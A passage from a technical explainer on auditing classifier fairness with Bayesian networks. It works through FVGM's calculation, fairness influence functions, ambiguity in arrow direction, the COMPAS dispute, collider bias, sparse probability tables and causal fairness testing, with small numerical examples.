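FVGM calculates this probability one feature at a time. Let A(i, t) be the probability that features i to n together contribute at least t. If feature i is 1, it contributes wᵢ, so the remaining features need to contribute only t − wᵢ. If it is 0, they still need to contribute t. When the features are independent and feature i is 1 with probability pᵢ,

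A(i, t) = pᵢ × A(i+1, t − wᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × A(i+1, t).

After the last feature, the probability is 1 if the remaining threshold is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. FVGM fixes the protected attribute instead of treating it as random, first at the value that gives the highest approval rate and then at the value that gives the lowest.

Ghosh and colleagues work through an example in which a classifier approves a person if P + Q + R − S ≥ 2. P is the protected attribute. The other features are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.4 for Q, 0.5 for R and 0.3 for S.

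For people with P = 1, the other features must contribute at least 1. If Q = 1, then R − S must be at least 0. This is certain when R = 1 and has probability 0.7 when R = 0, so the chance of approval is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If Q = 0, the person needs R = 1 and S = 0, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The approval rate for the group is therefore

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55.

People with P = 0 need Q = 1, R = 1 and S = 0, so their approval rate is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

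The calculation is efficient because different combinations often lead to the same remaining problem. For people with P = 1, both "Q = 1, R = 0" and "Q = 0, R = 1" leave a threshold of 0 with only S left to consider. FVGM calculates the answer, 0.7, once and stores it. It also stops early if the remaining features cannot reach the threshold or are certain to reach it.

With independent features, the number of steps is at most roughly the number of features times the number of values the remaining threshold can take. For 50 yes/no features and 1,000 possible thresholds, this is 50,000 steps, whereas the features have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

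### Adding the Bayesian network

To include correlations, FVGM replaces pᵢ with the probability in the network's table:

P(xᵢ = 1 | the values of its parents).

It processes each feature after its parents, so the parents' values are already known.

Suppose the network has one arrow, from P to Q, and Q equals 1 with probability 0.6 when P = 1 and 0.3 when P = 0. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65 for people with P = 1, and 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 for people with P = 0, which the paper rounds to 0.11.

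| Population | Rate, P = 1 | Rate, P = 0 | Parity gap | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q independent of P | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Q depends on P | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0.16 |

If a third of the population has P = 1, Q still equals 1 for 40% of people overall. Both rows then have the same classifier and the same overall share of each feature, so the difference between them comes entirely from the correlation between P and Q.

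FVGM can identify the favoured group from the sign of P's weight when the features are independent. With a network, it has to try both values of P, because a group that gets an extra point for P could have fewer people with Q.

FVGM does not allow arrows into protected attributes. Suppose the network represented the same population with an arrow from Q to P. The table for Q would contain only its overall probability of 0.4, and the table for P would contain the information about how Q differs between the groups. If FVGM set P to 1 and then used the table for Q, it would get 0.55 instead of 0.65. Without arrows into protected attributes, the remaining tables give the distribution of features within a group once FVGM has fixed that group. The network can still represent any population under this restriction, although some populations require more arrows.

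The network makes the calculation slower. FVGM goes through every combination of values of the features in the network, and stores results only for features outside it. If the network contains v of the n features, and the remaining threshold can take r values, the running time grows roughly in proportion to

2^v + (n − v) × r.

Each feature added to the network therefore doubles the first term.

### Converting real data

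FVGM needs yes/no features and whole-number weights, so it converts numerical features like age and income, along with weights that are not whole numbers. It divides each numerical feature into at most ten bins and creates one yes/no feature per bin. The weight of a bin is the original weight times the average value of the feature in that bin. FVGM then multiplies the weights by a whole number between 1 and 100 and rounds the results.

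The size of the multiplier can matter for fairness. The insurance classifier from the beginning had weights of 9.37 on income and −0.34 on age, and a threshold of 9.4. With a multiplier of 1, the weight on age would round to 0, and the converted classifier would no longer use age. With a multiplier of 10, the weight on age would be −3, the threshold would be 94, and an income bin with an average of 0.5 would have a weight of 47. A larger multiplier makes the rounded weights more precise but increases the number of possible thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues try different multipliers and numbers of bins, and choose the combination for which the converted classifier agrees best with the original on a validation dataset. FVGM's result is exact for the converted classifier and the learned network, but errors in either carry over into the result.

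Bins can also create a new kind of impossible input, because a person's income falls in exactly one bin but the network draws a separate yes/no value for each. If two bins each contained half of the population and the network drew them independently, a quarter of the modelled people would be in both bins and a quarter in neither. The paper describes no separate rule against this, so the network's arrows have to prevent it. With ten bins, whether a person is in the tenth depends on all nine others, so the tenth would need nine parents and a table with 512 rows.

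FVGM learns the graph by hill climbing. It tries small changes, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow, and keeps the one that most improves a score. It stops when no single change improves the score, although a quite different graph might still score higher. The score is K2, which measures how probable the records are under a given graph and tends to penalize arrows that improve the fit only slightly.

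### The accuracy test

To test FVGM's accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues generated populations for which they could calculate the exact ratio. Each population had two to five features. One was a yes/no protected attribute that split the population in half, and the others followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. They chose the mean of each bell curve at random between 0 and 1, separately for each group. The true outcome was positive if the sum of the unprotected features was high enough, so it did not depend directly on the protected attribute.

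For each number of features, they generated 100 populations, trained logistic regressions and linear SVMs on them, and compared the tools' average disparate impact ratios with the exact average. For SVMs with five features, the exact average was 0.089. FVGM's average was 0.094, while the averages for Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair were all at least 0.233.

FVGM was clearly the most accurate, but the test is easier than it looks. In these populations, the features are independent within each group and correlate only because their averages differ between the groups. A network could represent this with only arrows from the protected attribute to each other feature, plus any needed to keep the bins consistent. FVGM differs from Justicia in handling correlations within a group, such as that between education and income among women, but this test does not show how well it does so.

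Such correlations can change the result a lot. In the example with P, Q, R and S, suppose everyone with P = 0 and Q = 1 also has R = 1, but R still equals 1 for half of the people with P = 0. The share of each feature within each group is unchanged, but the approval rate for people with P = 0 doubles from 0.105 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the ratio doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. A tool that used only these shares would miss the change.

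It is also unclear why the other tools did so badly. Ghosh and colleagues say these tools ignore correlations between features, but Justicia can use separate probabilities for each group, which is the kind of correlation this test contains. It may have run with overall probabilities instead, or lost accuracy when it converted the features and the classifier. FairSquare and VeriFair can also take a population model in which each feature depends on the protected attribute, as in FairSquare's hiring example. The results probably reflect the populations the tools were given more than how the tools calculate.

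### Speed and uses

The speed test used five real datasets: Adult, German credit records, Titanic passengers, promotion exam results from the Ricci court case, and COMPAS, which concerns whether people will reoffend. Ghosh and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data in five ways, and used 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the unprotected features. This gave 100 problems, which they ran for both logistic regression and linear SVMs with a limit of 900 seconds per problem.

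| Tool | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| FairSquare | 5 or fewer |
| Justicia | About 80 |
| VeriFair | More than 90 |
| FVGM | 100 |

FVGM was also 10 to 100 times faster than the other tools. The paper does not give the number of features in the learned networks, so it's hard to predict from these results how long FVGM would take with a larger network.

They also used FVGM to check two methods that change the training data to make a classifier fairer. For sex in Adult, reweighing raised the disparate impact ratio by 0.96 and optimized pre-processing raised it by 0.43. Earlier measurements with Justicia, for logistic regression, showed increases of 0.58 and 0.59 with the same two methods. The classifiers may not have been identical, but reweighing did much better than optimized pre-processing when measured with FVGM, and the two were nearly equal when measured with Justicia. For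 sex in the German credit data, both methods made the ratio worse when measured with FVGM, by 0.06 and 0.12.

FVGM can also calculate what Ghosh and colleagues call path-specific causal fairness, a measure that gives every group the most favoured group's distribution of certain features. It resembles Jackson and VanderWeele's calculation, which gave Black men the test scores of white men. In the small example, people with P = 0 would have Q = 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. Their approval rate would rise to 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and the gap would fall from 0.545 to 0.44. The remaining gap comes from the point the classifier gives for P itself.

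### The fairness influence function

FVGM can also measure the influence of one feature or a set of features. Ghosh and colleagues define the fairness influence function of a set S for one group as

influence of S = approval rate of the group − approval rate after replacing the distribution of S with a uniform one.

A uniform distribution makes every value equally likely. The formula has the same form as the group version of Quantitative Input Influence, but Datta and colleagues draw the new values from the feature's overall distribution. Subtracting the feature's influence on one group from its influence on the other gives its influence on the gap between the groups, as long as the same group stays ahead.

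Ghosh and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, with a linear classifier that predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. It predicted reoffending for 46% of women and 61% of men. The favourable prediction is that a person will not reoffend, so the favourable rates are 0.54 for women and 0.39 for men, with a parity gap of 0.15 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.72. The influence of age was larger for men than for women. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the algorithm predicts almost the same probability of reoffending for women of different ages, whereas for men the predicted probability depends strongly on age.

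This conclusion does not follow for a linear classifier, which has only one weight for age, so ten more years change a woman's score by as much as a man's. The effect on decisions can still differ, because it depends on how many people in each group are close to the threshold and how far each group's real age distribution is from uniform. The result shows only that changing the ages would affect more decisions about men than about women in this population.

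### Does the uniform draw respect the network?

The definition does not specify what happens to the features that depend on S. An auditor who replaces the table for S with a uniform one and keeps the other tables performs downstream resampling with an unusual replacement distribution. If the auditor instead leaves the descendants of S unchanged, the draw is a form of independent resampling.

In both cases, the draw does not depend on the parents of S. In the moving company example, drawing certificates from their overall distribution made 15% of the inputs impossible. A uniform draw, which gives each applicant a certificate with probability 0.5, raises this to 25%.

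Bins make this worse if the auditor draws a uniform value for each bin separately. With ten age bins that are each "yes" with probability 0.5, only about 1% of the modelled people would be in exactly one bin. The paper does not state whether the auditor draws a value for each bin or chooses one bin per person.

The uniform draw has another problem, unrelated to impossible inputs. It changes both how common a feature is in the population and how the feature relates to the protected attribute. The example with P, Q, R and S separates these two effects. In this example, only P has descendants, so independent and downstream resampling give the same result.

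| Change | Rate, P = 1 | Rate, P = 0 | Parity gap | Influence on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.545 | – |
| Q uniform | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.12 |
| Q from its overall distribution | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.135 |
| R, either way | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0 |
| S uniform | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.07 |
| S from its overall distribution | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0 |

S is equally common in both groups and independent of everything else, so it cannot create a difference between them. The uniform draw still gives it an influence of 0.07, because it raises the share of people with S = 1 from 0.3 to 0.5, which makes approval less likely in both groups, but especially in the favoured one. R has no such influence only because its probability is already 0.5. To find the source of a gap, an auditor should therefore draw the new values from the feature's overall distribution.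 FVGM could do this just as easily, since only one table changes.

### A later definition that adds up to the gap

The team later redefined the fairness influence function in *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022). The new version leaves the input distribution unchanged and divides the existing gap among the features, so that their influences add up to the whole gap.

The method uses the variance of the decisions within each group. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance of its yes/no decisions is p × (1 − p), and dividing this by 1 − p gives p again. The parity gap can therefore be written as

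gap = V₁ / (1 − p₁) − V₂ / (1 − p₂),

where V₁ and p₁ are the variance and approval rate of the most favoured group, and V₂ and p₂ are those of the least favoured. The next step is to split each group's variance into parts that come from single features and parts that come from combinations of features. The part for fitness, for example, is the variance of the approval rate across different levels of fitness. The influence of fitness is its scaled part in the favoured group minus its scaled part in the other.

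Ghosh and colleagues return to the insurance tree, which in this version approves 69.5% of young applicants and 16.5% of elderly ones. The influence is 0.355 for fitness, 0.098 for income, and 0.055 for the combination of the two. These add up to about 0.51, slightly below the gap of 0.53 because they are estimates. Ghosh and colleagues then lower the income threshold for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55, which helps the elderly. The gap almost disappears, and the influence of income falls to −0.388, which offsets 0.322 for fitness and 0.07 for the combination.

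Their program, FairXplainer, estimates the parts by fitting smooth curves to the classifier's decisions on a dataset. It needs neither a Bayesian network nor the classifier's formula. It also doesn't need to test altered records, so it avoids contradictory ones like the never-married husband. Its influences add up to the gap, which makes them easier to report than those from downstream resampling, where two features on the same path can each account for the whole gap.

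The influences add up to the gap, but they do not necessarily identify its source. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the formula gives an influence of 0.143 to Q, 0.139 to R and 0.145 to S, and the remaining 0.119 to combinations of them. R and S are equally common in both groups, yet they receive about as much as Q. P receives nothing because everyone within a group has the same value of P, so it adds no variance. However, if the auditor removes the correlation between P and Q, a gap of 0.41 remains, and all of it comes from the point that the classifier gives for P.

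Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case of this. If a classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the decisions do not vary within either group, so every feature has zero influence even though the gap is 1. They attribute that gap to the protected attribute alone. The small example suggests that the same problem can affect less extreme classifiers. An auditor who suspects direct use of a protected attribute should test for it separately.

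Other researchers still use both approaches. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models* (2025) also divides unfairness into parts, but it separates the contribution of the protected attribute from that of the features correlated with it. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* proposes comparing a model's fairness before and after shuffling a feature. Shuffling resamples the feature independently, so it has the same risk of creating impossible inputs.

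## Errors in the network: arrow direction and sparse data

FVGM calculates exact approval rates, but only for the population that its Bayesian network describes. An auditor who learns the network from data can point an arrow the wrong way, or fill a table with probabilities estimated from a handful of people. Wrong probabilities can distort any audit that uses the network, while a reversed arrow can change the result of downstream resampling even when the modelled population is correct.

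### Three graphs for the same applicants

The network for the moving company was sex → L → C, where L is whether an applicant can lift the load and C is whether they hold the certificate. Rule A hires every certificate holder, Rule B hires every certificate holder who can lift the load, and both have a parity gap of 0.36. Two other graphs fit the data on these applicants equally well.

The graph sex ← L ← C starts with the certificate, which 30% of applicants hold. Everyone with the certificate can lift the load, as can 29% of the others. Men make up 80% of the people who can lift it and 20% of those who cannot. Multiplying along the graph gives 0.7 × 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.16 for men who can lift the load but have no certificate, the same share as before. The other combinations also match. The graph sex ← L → C starts with L and gives the same joint distribution. More records would not help the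 auditor choose, because each possible record has the same probability under all three graphs.

Downstream resampling of L sets L to "yes" with probability 0.5, regardless of L's parents, and redraws its descendants. The three graphs differ in which features are L's parents and which are its descendants.

- **sex → L → C:** The auditor redraws the certificate. As before, the gap disappears and L has an influence of 0.36 on each rule.
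- **sex ← L ← C:** The certificate stays as it was and the auditor redraws sex. L no longer depends on the certificate, so 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the inputs are certificate holders who cannot lift. Sex now depends only on L, so 30% of men and 30% of women hold certificates. Rule A's gap is therefore 0 and the influence is 0.36. Rule B hires 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the men and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the women, which leaves a gap of 0.18 and an influence of 0.18.
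- **sex ← L → C:** L has no parents, so the auditor redraws it from the distribution it already had, and then redraws sex and the certificate from their usual tables. The modified distribution equals the original one, and both influences are 0.

| Graph | Features redrawn | Impossible inputs | Influence on Rule A | Influence on Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sex → L → C | L, C | 0% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
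| sex ← L ← C | L, sex | 15% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| sex ← L → C | L, sex, C | 0% | 0 | 0 |

These figures group people by their redrawn sex. The downstream algorithm given earlier keeps people in their original group, which makes no difference if sex is not a descendant of L. With the original groups, the influences would still depend on the graph. They would be 0 and 0.18 under sex ← L ← C, and 0.36 and 0.36 under sex ← L → C.

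The direction of the arrows matters when an auditor cuts arrows, but not when the auditor only samples people from the network or calculates a gap in the unmodified population.

### What the data can settle

Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent in this way exactly when they connect the same pairs of features, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a feature with arrows from two parents that are not connected to each other. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats this equivalence as one more reason not to interpret the arrows of an ordinary Bayesian network as causal.

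Data can rule out some arrow directions. The graph sex → L ← C connects the same pairs as the other three but has a v-structure at L. It implies that men and women hold certificates equally often, whereas the real shares are 48% and 12%.

If an auditor bars arrows into sex, as FVGM does for protected attributes, only the graph sex → L → C remains. The arrow between sex and L must point to L, and an arrow from the certificate (C) to L would then create the v-structure that the data rule out.

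This works because the example is simple. In the variant where only 40% of the women who can lift hold a certificate, every pair of features needs an arrow, so no v-structure is possible and all six ways of ordering the features fit equally well. Barring arrows into sex leaves two graphs, one with L → C and one with C → L. With L → C, the influence of L is 0.3 on each rule. With C → L, L has no descendants, and its influence is 0 on Rule A and 0.2 on Rule B. To choose the right graph, the auditor has to know that people earn the certificate by lifting the load.

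On real data, programs that learn graphs often disagree. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard programs on the Adult dataset, with income as the outcome. The PC algorithm produced a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) kept the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race to income. Fast Causal Inference, which allows for unrecorded common causes, left most of the relevant arrows without a definite direction. The only complete path it found from a protected attribute started at marital status.

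The estimated effects vary as much as the graphs. In *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025), the total effect of age, sex and race on income in the Adult dataset is 0.39 with PC, 0.21 with GES and 0.008 with the paper's own method.

Zanna and colleagues argue that "unresolved" should be an acceptable audit result. An auditor can also calculate the answer for every plausible graph. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, relearn the graph from resampled data, list the graphs that agree with what experts know, and report how much the fairness measure varies. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) instead weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data. These weights cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs, since those fit equally well. In the moving company example, an auditor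 who did not know which way the arrows point should report that the influence of L on Rule A is either 0 or 0.36.

### Fair and unfair paths in COMPAS

In a causal Bayesian network, each arrow stands for a process in the world, and changing one process leaves the others unchanged. Downstream resampling depends on this assumption. Chiappa and Isaac use such networks to re-examine the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

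The dispute concerned defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The news organization ProPublica called this bias. The company behind COMPAS replied that people with the same rating reoffended about equally often, regardless of race. Both descriptions are accurate. Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending (52% against 39%), and when these rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards.

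Chiappa and Isaac think both standards miss the point because they take the recorded outcomes as given. Police patrol some neighbourhoods much more than others, often those with more non-white and low-income residents. Race can therefore affect whether the records show a new offence, through neighbourhood and the number of prior arrests. A tool that predicted the records perfectly would satisfy both standards but reproduce any unfairness in the policing.

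They propose deciding first which paths from the protected attribute are unfair. To estimate how a person would have fared without the unfair influence, the auditor corrects the features that the protected attribute affects through an unfair path. The auditor keeps the features that don't descend from the protected attribute and those it affects only in fair ways. For example, if the path from race to prior arrests is unfair, a Black defendant's arrest count has to change to what it would have been for a white defendant; otherwise, it stays the same.

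The choice of which arrows to treat as unfair can matter more than the classifier. In the variant of the hiring example where women who can lift are less likely to hold a certificate, Rule A hires 48% of the men and 8% of the women. The auditor can treat each of the arrows sex → L (lifting ability) and sex → C (certificate) as fair or unfair. To remove an unfair arrow, the auditor draws the women's values for that feature from the men's table.

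| Unfair arrows | What changes for women | Women's hiring rate | Unfair part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | 0.08 | 0 |
| sex → C | Certificates, given their own lifting ability | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| sex → L | Lifting ability, then certificates at the women's rate | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Both | Lifting ability and certificates | 0.48 | 0.40 |

An examiner who fails capable women would make sex → C unfair. It is harder to say whether sex → L is unfair. With the same hiring rule and network, the unfair part of the gap could be anything from none to all of it. Chiappa and Isaac also warn that a wrong graph or badly estimated tables can make the results imprecise, and they do not offer a way to avoid this.

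### Can an auditor intervene on race or sex?

Some of these calculations estimate what would have happened if a woman had been a man. A common objection is that this hypothetical has no clear meaning. A company can teach someone to lift a load, but nobody can change a person's race or sex and leave the rest of their life unchanged. Race and sex affect where people live, what they study and how others treat them from birth. Some of the features that a network shows as effects of race may be part of what race means in a particular society, and an arrow from race to such a feature would not connect two separate things.

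One reply is to change only what the decision-maker sees. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes US tests in which pairs of research assistants apply for the same job with equivalent qualifications but a different sex or age. When the decision-maker is software, the auditor can change the entry for sex. This doesn't require changing anyone's sex, but like independent resampling, it detects only direct use of the feature.

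Another reply is to intervene on the other features and use race or sex only to divide people into groups. Jackson and VanderWeele did this when they equalized test scores between Black and white men. Similarly, resampling L under sex → L → C shows how large the hiring gap would be if men and women were equally likely to be able to lift. That question is clear whatever one thinks about intervening on sex itself. This approach seems better for most audits of a parity gap, but it does not answer the harder question, which Chiappa and Isaac also consider, of whether a college would have admitted a particular rejected woman if she had been a man.

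### Common effects and false associations

A feature that two others both affect is called a collider. Selecting people by a collider can create an association between its causes.

Suppose half of a company's applicants have a certificate and half have experience, independently of each other. The company interviews everyone who has at least one of the two. Among interviewees with experience, half have a certificate, but among those without experience, all do. An auditor who learns a network from the interview records will find a strong association between the two that does not exist among applicants. The network will also give probability zero to applicants with neither qualification, although a quarter of applicants have neither. A lender that keeps records only of the people it approved would cause the same problem.

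A classifier can also learn a false association. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a music degree with ability tests at the start and end. Both scores depend on aptitude, which nobody records directly, and discrimination lowers women's scores on the first test. The first score is therefore a collider of sex and aptitude. For example, suppose aptitude has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both sexes. The final score equals aptitude, and the first score is aptitude plus 1 for men and aptitude minus 1 for women.

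If a linear model uses only the first score, its best prediction of the final score is half the first score. It predicts an average of 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, although their actual final scores have the same average. A model that also uses sex can subtract the examiner's bias and predict every final score correctly. Resampling sex independently would show that the accurate model uses sex and the biased one does not. An auditor who relied on this test alone would therefore object to the accurate model instead of the biased one.

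Xu and colleagues argue that colliders can also make a paired test misleading. In their example, a program predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. All six employees are highly educated, and the program predicts more than $50,000 for two of the three white employees and one of the three Black employees. It predicts more than $50,000 for everyone in suburb A and no one in suburb B. Changing an employee's race while holding suburb fixed doesn't change the prediction, so the program passes the paired test.

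They call this result wrong because suburb should not affect salary and because holding suburb fixed hides a racial difference. The difference is real, but these six predictions look like an ordinary proxy problem. The program appears to use suburb and ignore race, and the paired test correctly reflects that. The causal argument fits better when the outcome is a person's actual salary, which can affect where they live.

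Their general rule is still useful. To estimate the direct effect of a protected attribute on an outcome, an auditor should hold fixed the outcome's other direct causes and may add indirect causes, but should not hold fixed anything the outcome affects.

### Tables with too few people

Even with the right graph, some tables will be estimated from very little data. In the 32,561 Adult records used earlier, only 311 people have the race value "Amer-Indian-Eskimo". The 16 education levels and 7 marital statuses make 112 combinations, with an average of fewer than three of these people in each. If race, education and marital status are all parents of occupation, a row with three people can give a positive probability to at most three of the 14 occupations. At least 11 occupations get zero, even if they are possible. Some rows will have no people and therefore no estimate.

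Suppose 30% of the real people in some row have a high income. If the sample has only three people in that row, there is a 34% chance that none of them do (0.7³ = 0.343), and the network would then assign everyone in that row zero probability of a high income. Errors in different rows partly cancel out in a group's overall approval rate, but the result for a rule that depends on a few specific combinations of feature values can still be badly wrong.

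The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. With add-one smoothing,

P(value | parents) = (people in the row with that value + 1) / (people in the row + number of possible values).

Smoothing prevents false zeros but also removes true ones. In Adult, the table for relationship has six possible values, and about 10,700 people have never married. If the table depends only on marital status and none of these people is a husband, smoothing gives a never-married person a negligible chance of being one, about 1 in 10,700. If the table also depends on race and education, a row for never-married people may contain only three people. Someone drawn from that row then has a 1/9 chance of being a husband and the same chance of being a wife, so 22% of the people drawn from it are impossible inputs. In an empty row, a third are.

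Smoothing therefore produces the highest share of impossible inputs for the smallest groups. An audit by race could compare mostly realistic white applicants with American Indian applicants, a substantial share of whom could not exist.

The auditor can avoid this by listing the forbidden combinations and adding counts only to the allowed values. Another option is to borrow from a larger group:

P(value | parents) = (people in the row with that value + m × share in the larger group) / (people in the row + m).

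Here m is the number of imaginary people the auditor adds. If the larger group is everyone who has never married, the share of husbands is zero and stays zero in every smaller row. The imaginary people may make the small group look more like the rest of the population than it is, which could hide part of the gap the auditor wants to measure.

Small samples also affect the graph. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used records of 299 heart failure patients and a graph with 27 connections that they had built with a medical expert. Four learning programs found between 6 and 10 of those connections. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with a learned one. The standard deviation with the expert's graph was over 39%, so neither the size nor the sign of the estimated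 effect means much.

### Checking the network on held-out records

An auditor can test a network on records that played no part in building it. The standard measure is the average log probability,

score = (1/n) × sum over the n held-out records of ln P(record).

A higher score is better. If one network scores 0.3 more than another, it gives a typical held-out record about 1.35 times the probability. A false zero is easy to detect, because a single real record with probability zero makes the score minus infinity.

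The score is much less sensitive to impossible inputs. A network that assigns them 2% of its probability scores only about 0.02 worse. The auditor should therefore also draw a large sample from the network and count the impossible inputs, such as never-married husbands and seventeen-year-olds with doctorates.

For an audit, the most relevant check is probably to run the classifier on held-out people from each group and compare their approval rates with the network's. This check is also imprecise for small groups. Holding out 30% of the 311 American Indian records gives a test set of 93 people, and an approval rate of 20% among them has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

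No check of this kind can detect an arrow that points the wrong way within a set of equivalent graphs. The three graphs for the moving company would get the same score on any held-out records.

### A causal graph as a guide for fairness tests

Two recent studies use causal graphs in automated fairness testing. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses one to help find discriminatory decisions, where two records differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions. Existing test generators search for such pairs by changing the other features more or less at random.

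Du and Chen's method, CausalFT, first learns a causal graph from the training data. Among the features that the protected attribute directly affects, it picks the one with the strongest effect. For gender in the Adult dataset, this feature is relationship. During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in the protected attribute and the chosen feature, and the generator changes only the other features. Finally, CausalFT looks for a real test record that differs from a generated one only in the protected attribute, so that every pair it counts meets the original definition.

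Du and Chen tried this with six generators, four classifiers, eight datasets and three measures of success, in 1,296 comparisons. CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of them, or 93%. In one case on Dutch census data, the number of discriminatory records among 10,000 rose from 3,020 to 3,440. CausalFT also beat a version that chose the extra feature by correlation in 64% of comparisons, and the two did about equally well in most of the others.

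This is decent evidence that the graph helps the search, but weaker evidence that the graph is correct. When Du and Chen relearned it from resampled data, pairs of graphs differed by only 1.6 arrows on average, compared with 2.1 for PC and 2.6 for GES. That consistency doesn't show that the arrows are correct, because a program can make the same mistake every time. In their graph for Adult, age affects gender through marital status, which cannot be true. Their learning method, LiNGAM, can choose between otherwise equivalent graphs because it assumes linear relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve. These assumptions are hard to interpret for categories coded as numbers, such as 3 for "Separated" and 4 for "Married-civ-spouse".

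CausalFT keeps each value within its observed range, and one record in every final pair is real, but the other can still be impossible. Du and Chen deliberately do not constrain the protected attribute, because doing so could itself be discriminatory. As a result, changing a husband's sex can produce a female husband.

Two of their three success measures are gaps between groups in the generated records, and they count a larger gap as a better result. This is questionable because the gap depends on which records the generator produces. For sex in Adult, the average parity gap of one type of neural network ranged from 0.061 to 0.130 across the generators, with and without CausalFT, and neither figure measures how the network treats real applicants.

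### Changing the graph to test fairness advice

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses causal graphs to test whether common advice about building fair classifiers, such as whether to remove the protected attribute from the training data, still works on a slightly different dataset.

They first learn a graph that leaves some arrows unresolved, then list every equivalent graph and fit 1,000 versions of each with slightly different weights. They generate a dataset from each version, train classifiers on it, and measure the equal opportunity gap with and without the advice. They then look for two datasets that give opposite results. *Causal Graph Fuzzing for Fair ML Software Development* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this could happen in a car insurance example, where dropping race increased the gap by 0.13 with the original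 graph and reduced it by 0.1 with an altered one.

In Adult, one of six datasets in the 2026 study, GES left the direction of two arrows unresolved, including the one between gender and occupation, so there were four possible graphs. With gender → occupation, dropping other features from training often increased the gap, by up to 0.15, while with occupation → gender it always reduced the gap. Monjezi and colleagues consider both directions reasonable, because society may partly define gender through occupation. An auditor who bars arrows into protected attributes would exclude occupation → gender.

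They also tested two methods that adjust a trained classifier's decisions to reduce bias. One gave consistent results in 5 of 15 combinations of classifier and dataset, and the other in 2. When they repeated the feature selection tests on the original datasets without causal graphs, the results varied much less.

Some of the figures are hard to rely on. According to the text, dropping gender in Adult reduced the gap by 0.13 with one graph and increased it by 0.09 with another, but the results table shows reductions of 0.01 and 0.47 for logistic regression. With the larger reduction, the F1 score, which combines how many positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive predictions are correct, fell by 0.65. A classifier whose F1 score has fallen this much may have a small gap only because it makes almost no positive predictions.

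The generated records are also not very realistic. Monjezi and colleagues tested whether each record was close enough to a cluster of real ones. About 95% of held-out Adult records passed, but only 40% to 53% of the records from the learned graphs did, depending on the program used to learn the graph. Before training, they removed the records that failed. A distance test can still miss a record of a never-married husband, because it may differ from a real record in only one feature.

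With unrestricted probability tables, equivalent graphs can represent exactly the same populations, so advice that works in one should work in the other. The equivalent graphs in the study produced different datasets because it uses simple formulas instead of full tables, and reversing an arrow changes which populations those formulas can describe. In some of the contradictory pairs, the two graphs have identical arrows and differ only in their weights. The experiments therefore give a useful warning that fairness advice is sensitive to errors in estimating the population, but they are much weaker evidence about the direction of the arrows.

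## What the calculation costs

An auditor who uses a Bayesian network has to store its tables, learn its graph, calculate probabilities from it, and run the audit. The tables take up almost no space, and the auditor usually has to learn the graph only once per population. Exact probabilities can take too long to calculate to be practical, but many audits can avoid them by using the network to generate a random sample of simulated people.

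### Storing the tables

Twenty yes/no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A full table of the joint distribution needs 1,048,575 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. If each feature in a network has at most three parents, each conditional probability table has at most 2³ = 8 rows with one number per row, so the network needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

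Tables grow quickly with the number of parents. A yes/no feature with ten yes/no parents needs 1,024 numbers. In Adult, a table for occupation with race, education and marital status as parents has 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 rows. With 14 occupations, each row needs 13 numbers, or 7,280 in total. A computer can store that easily, but the auditor will run out of data long before running out of memory, since the 32,561 records used earlier average only 58 per row.

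### Learning the graph

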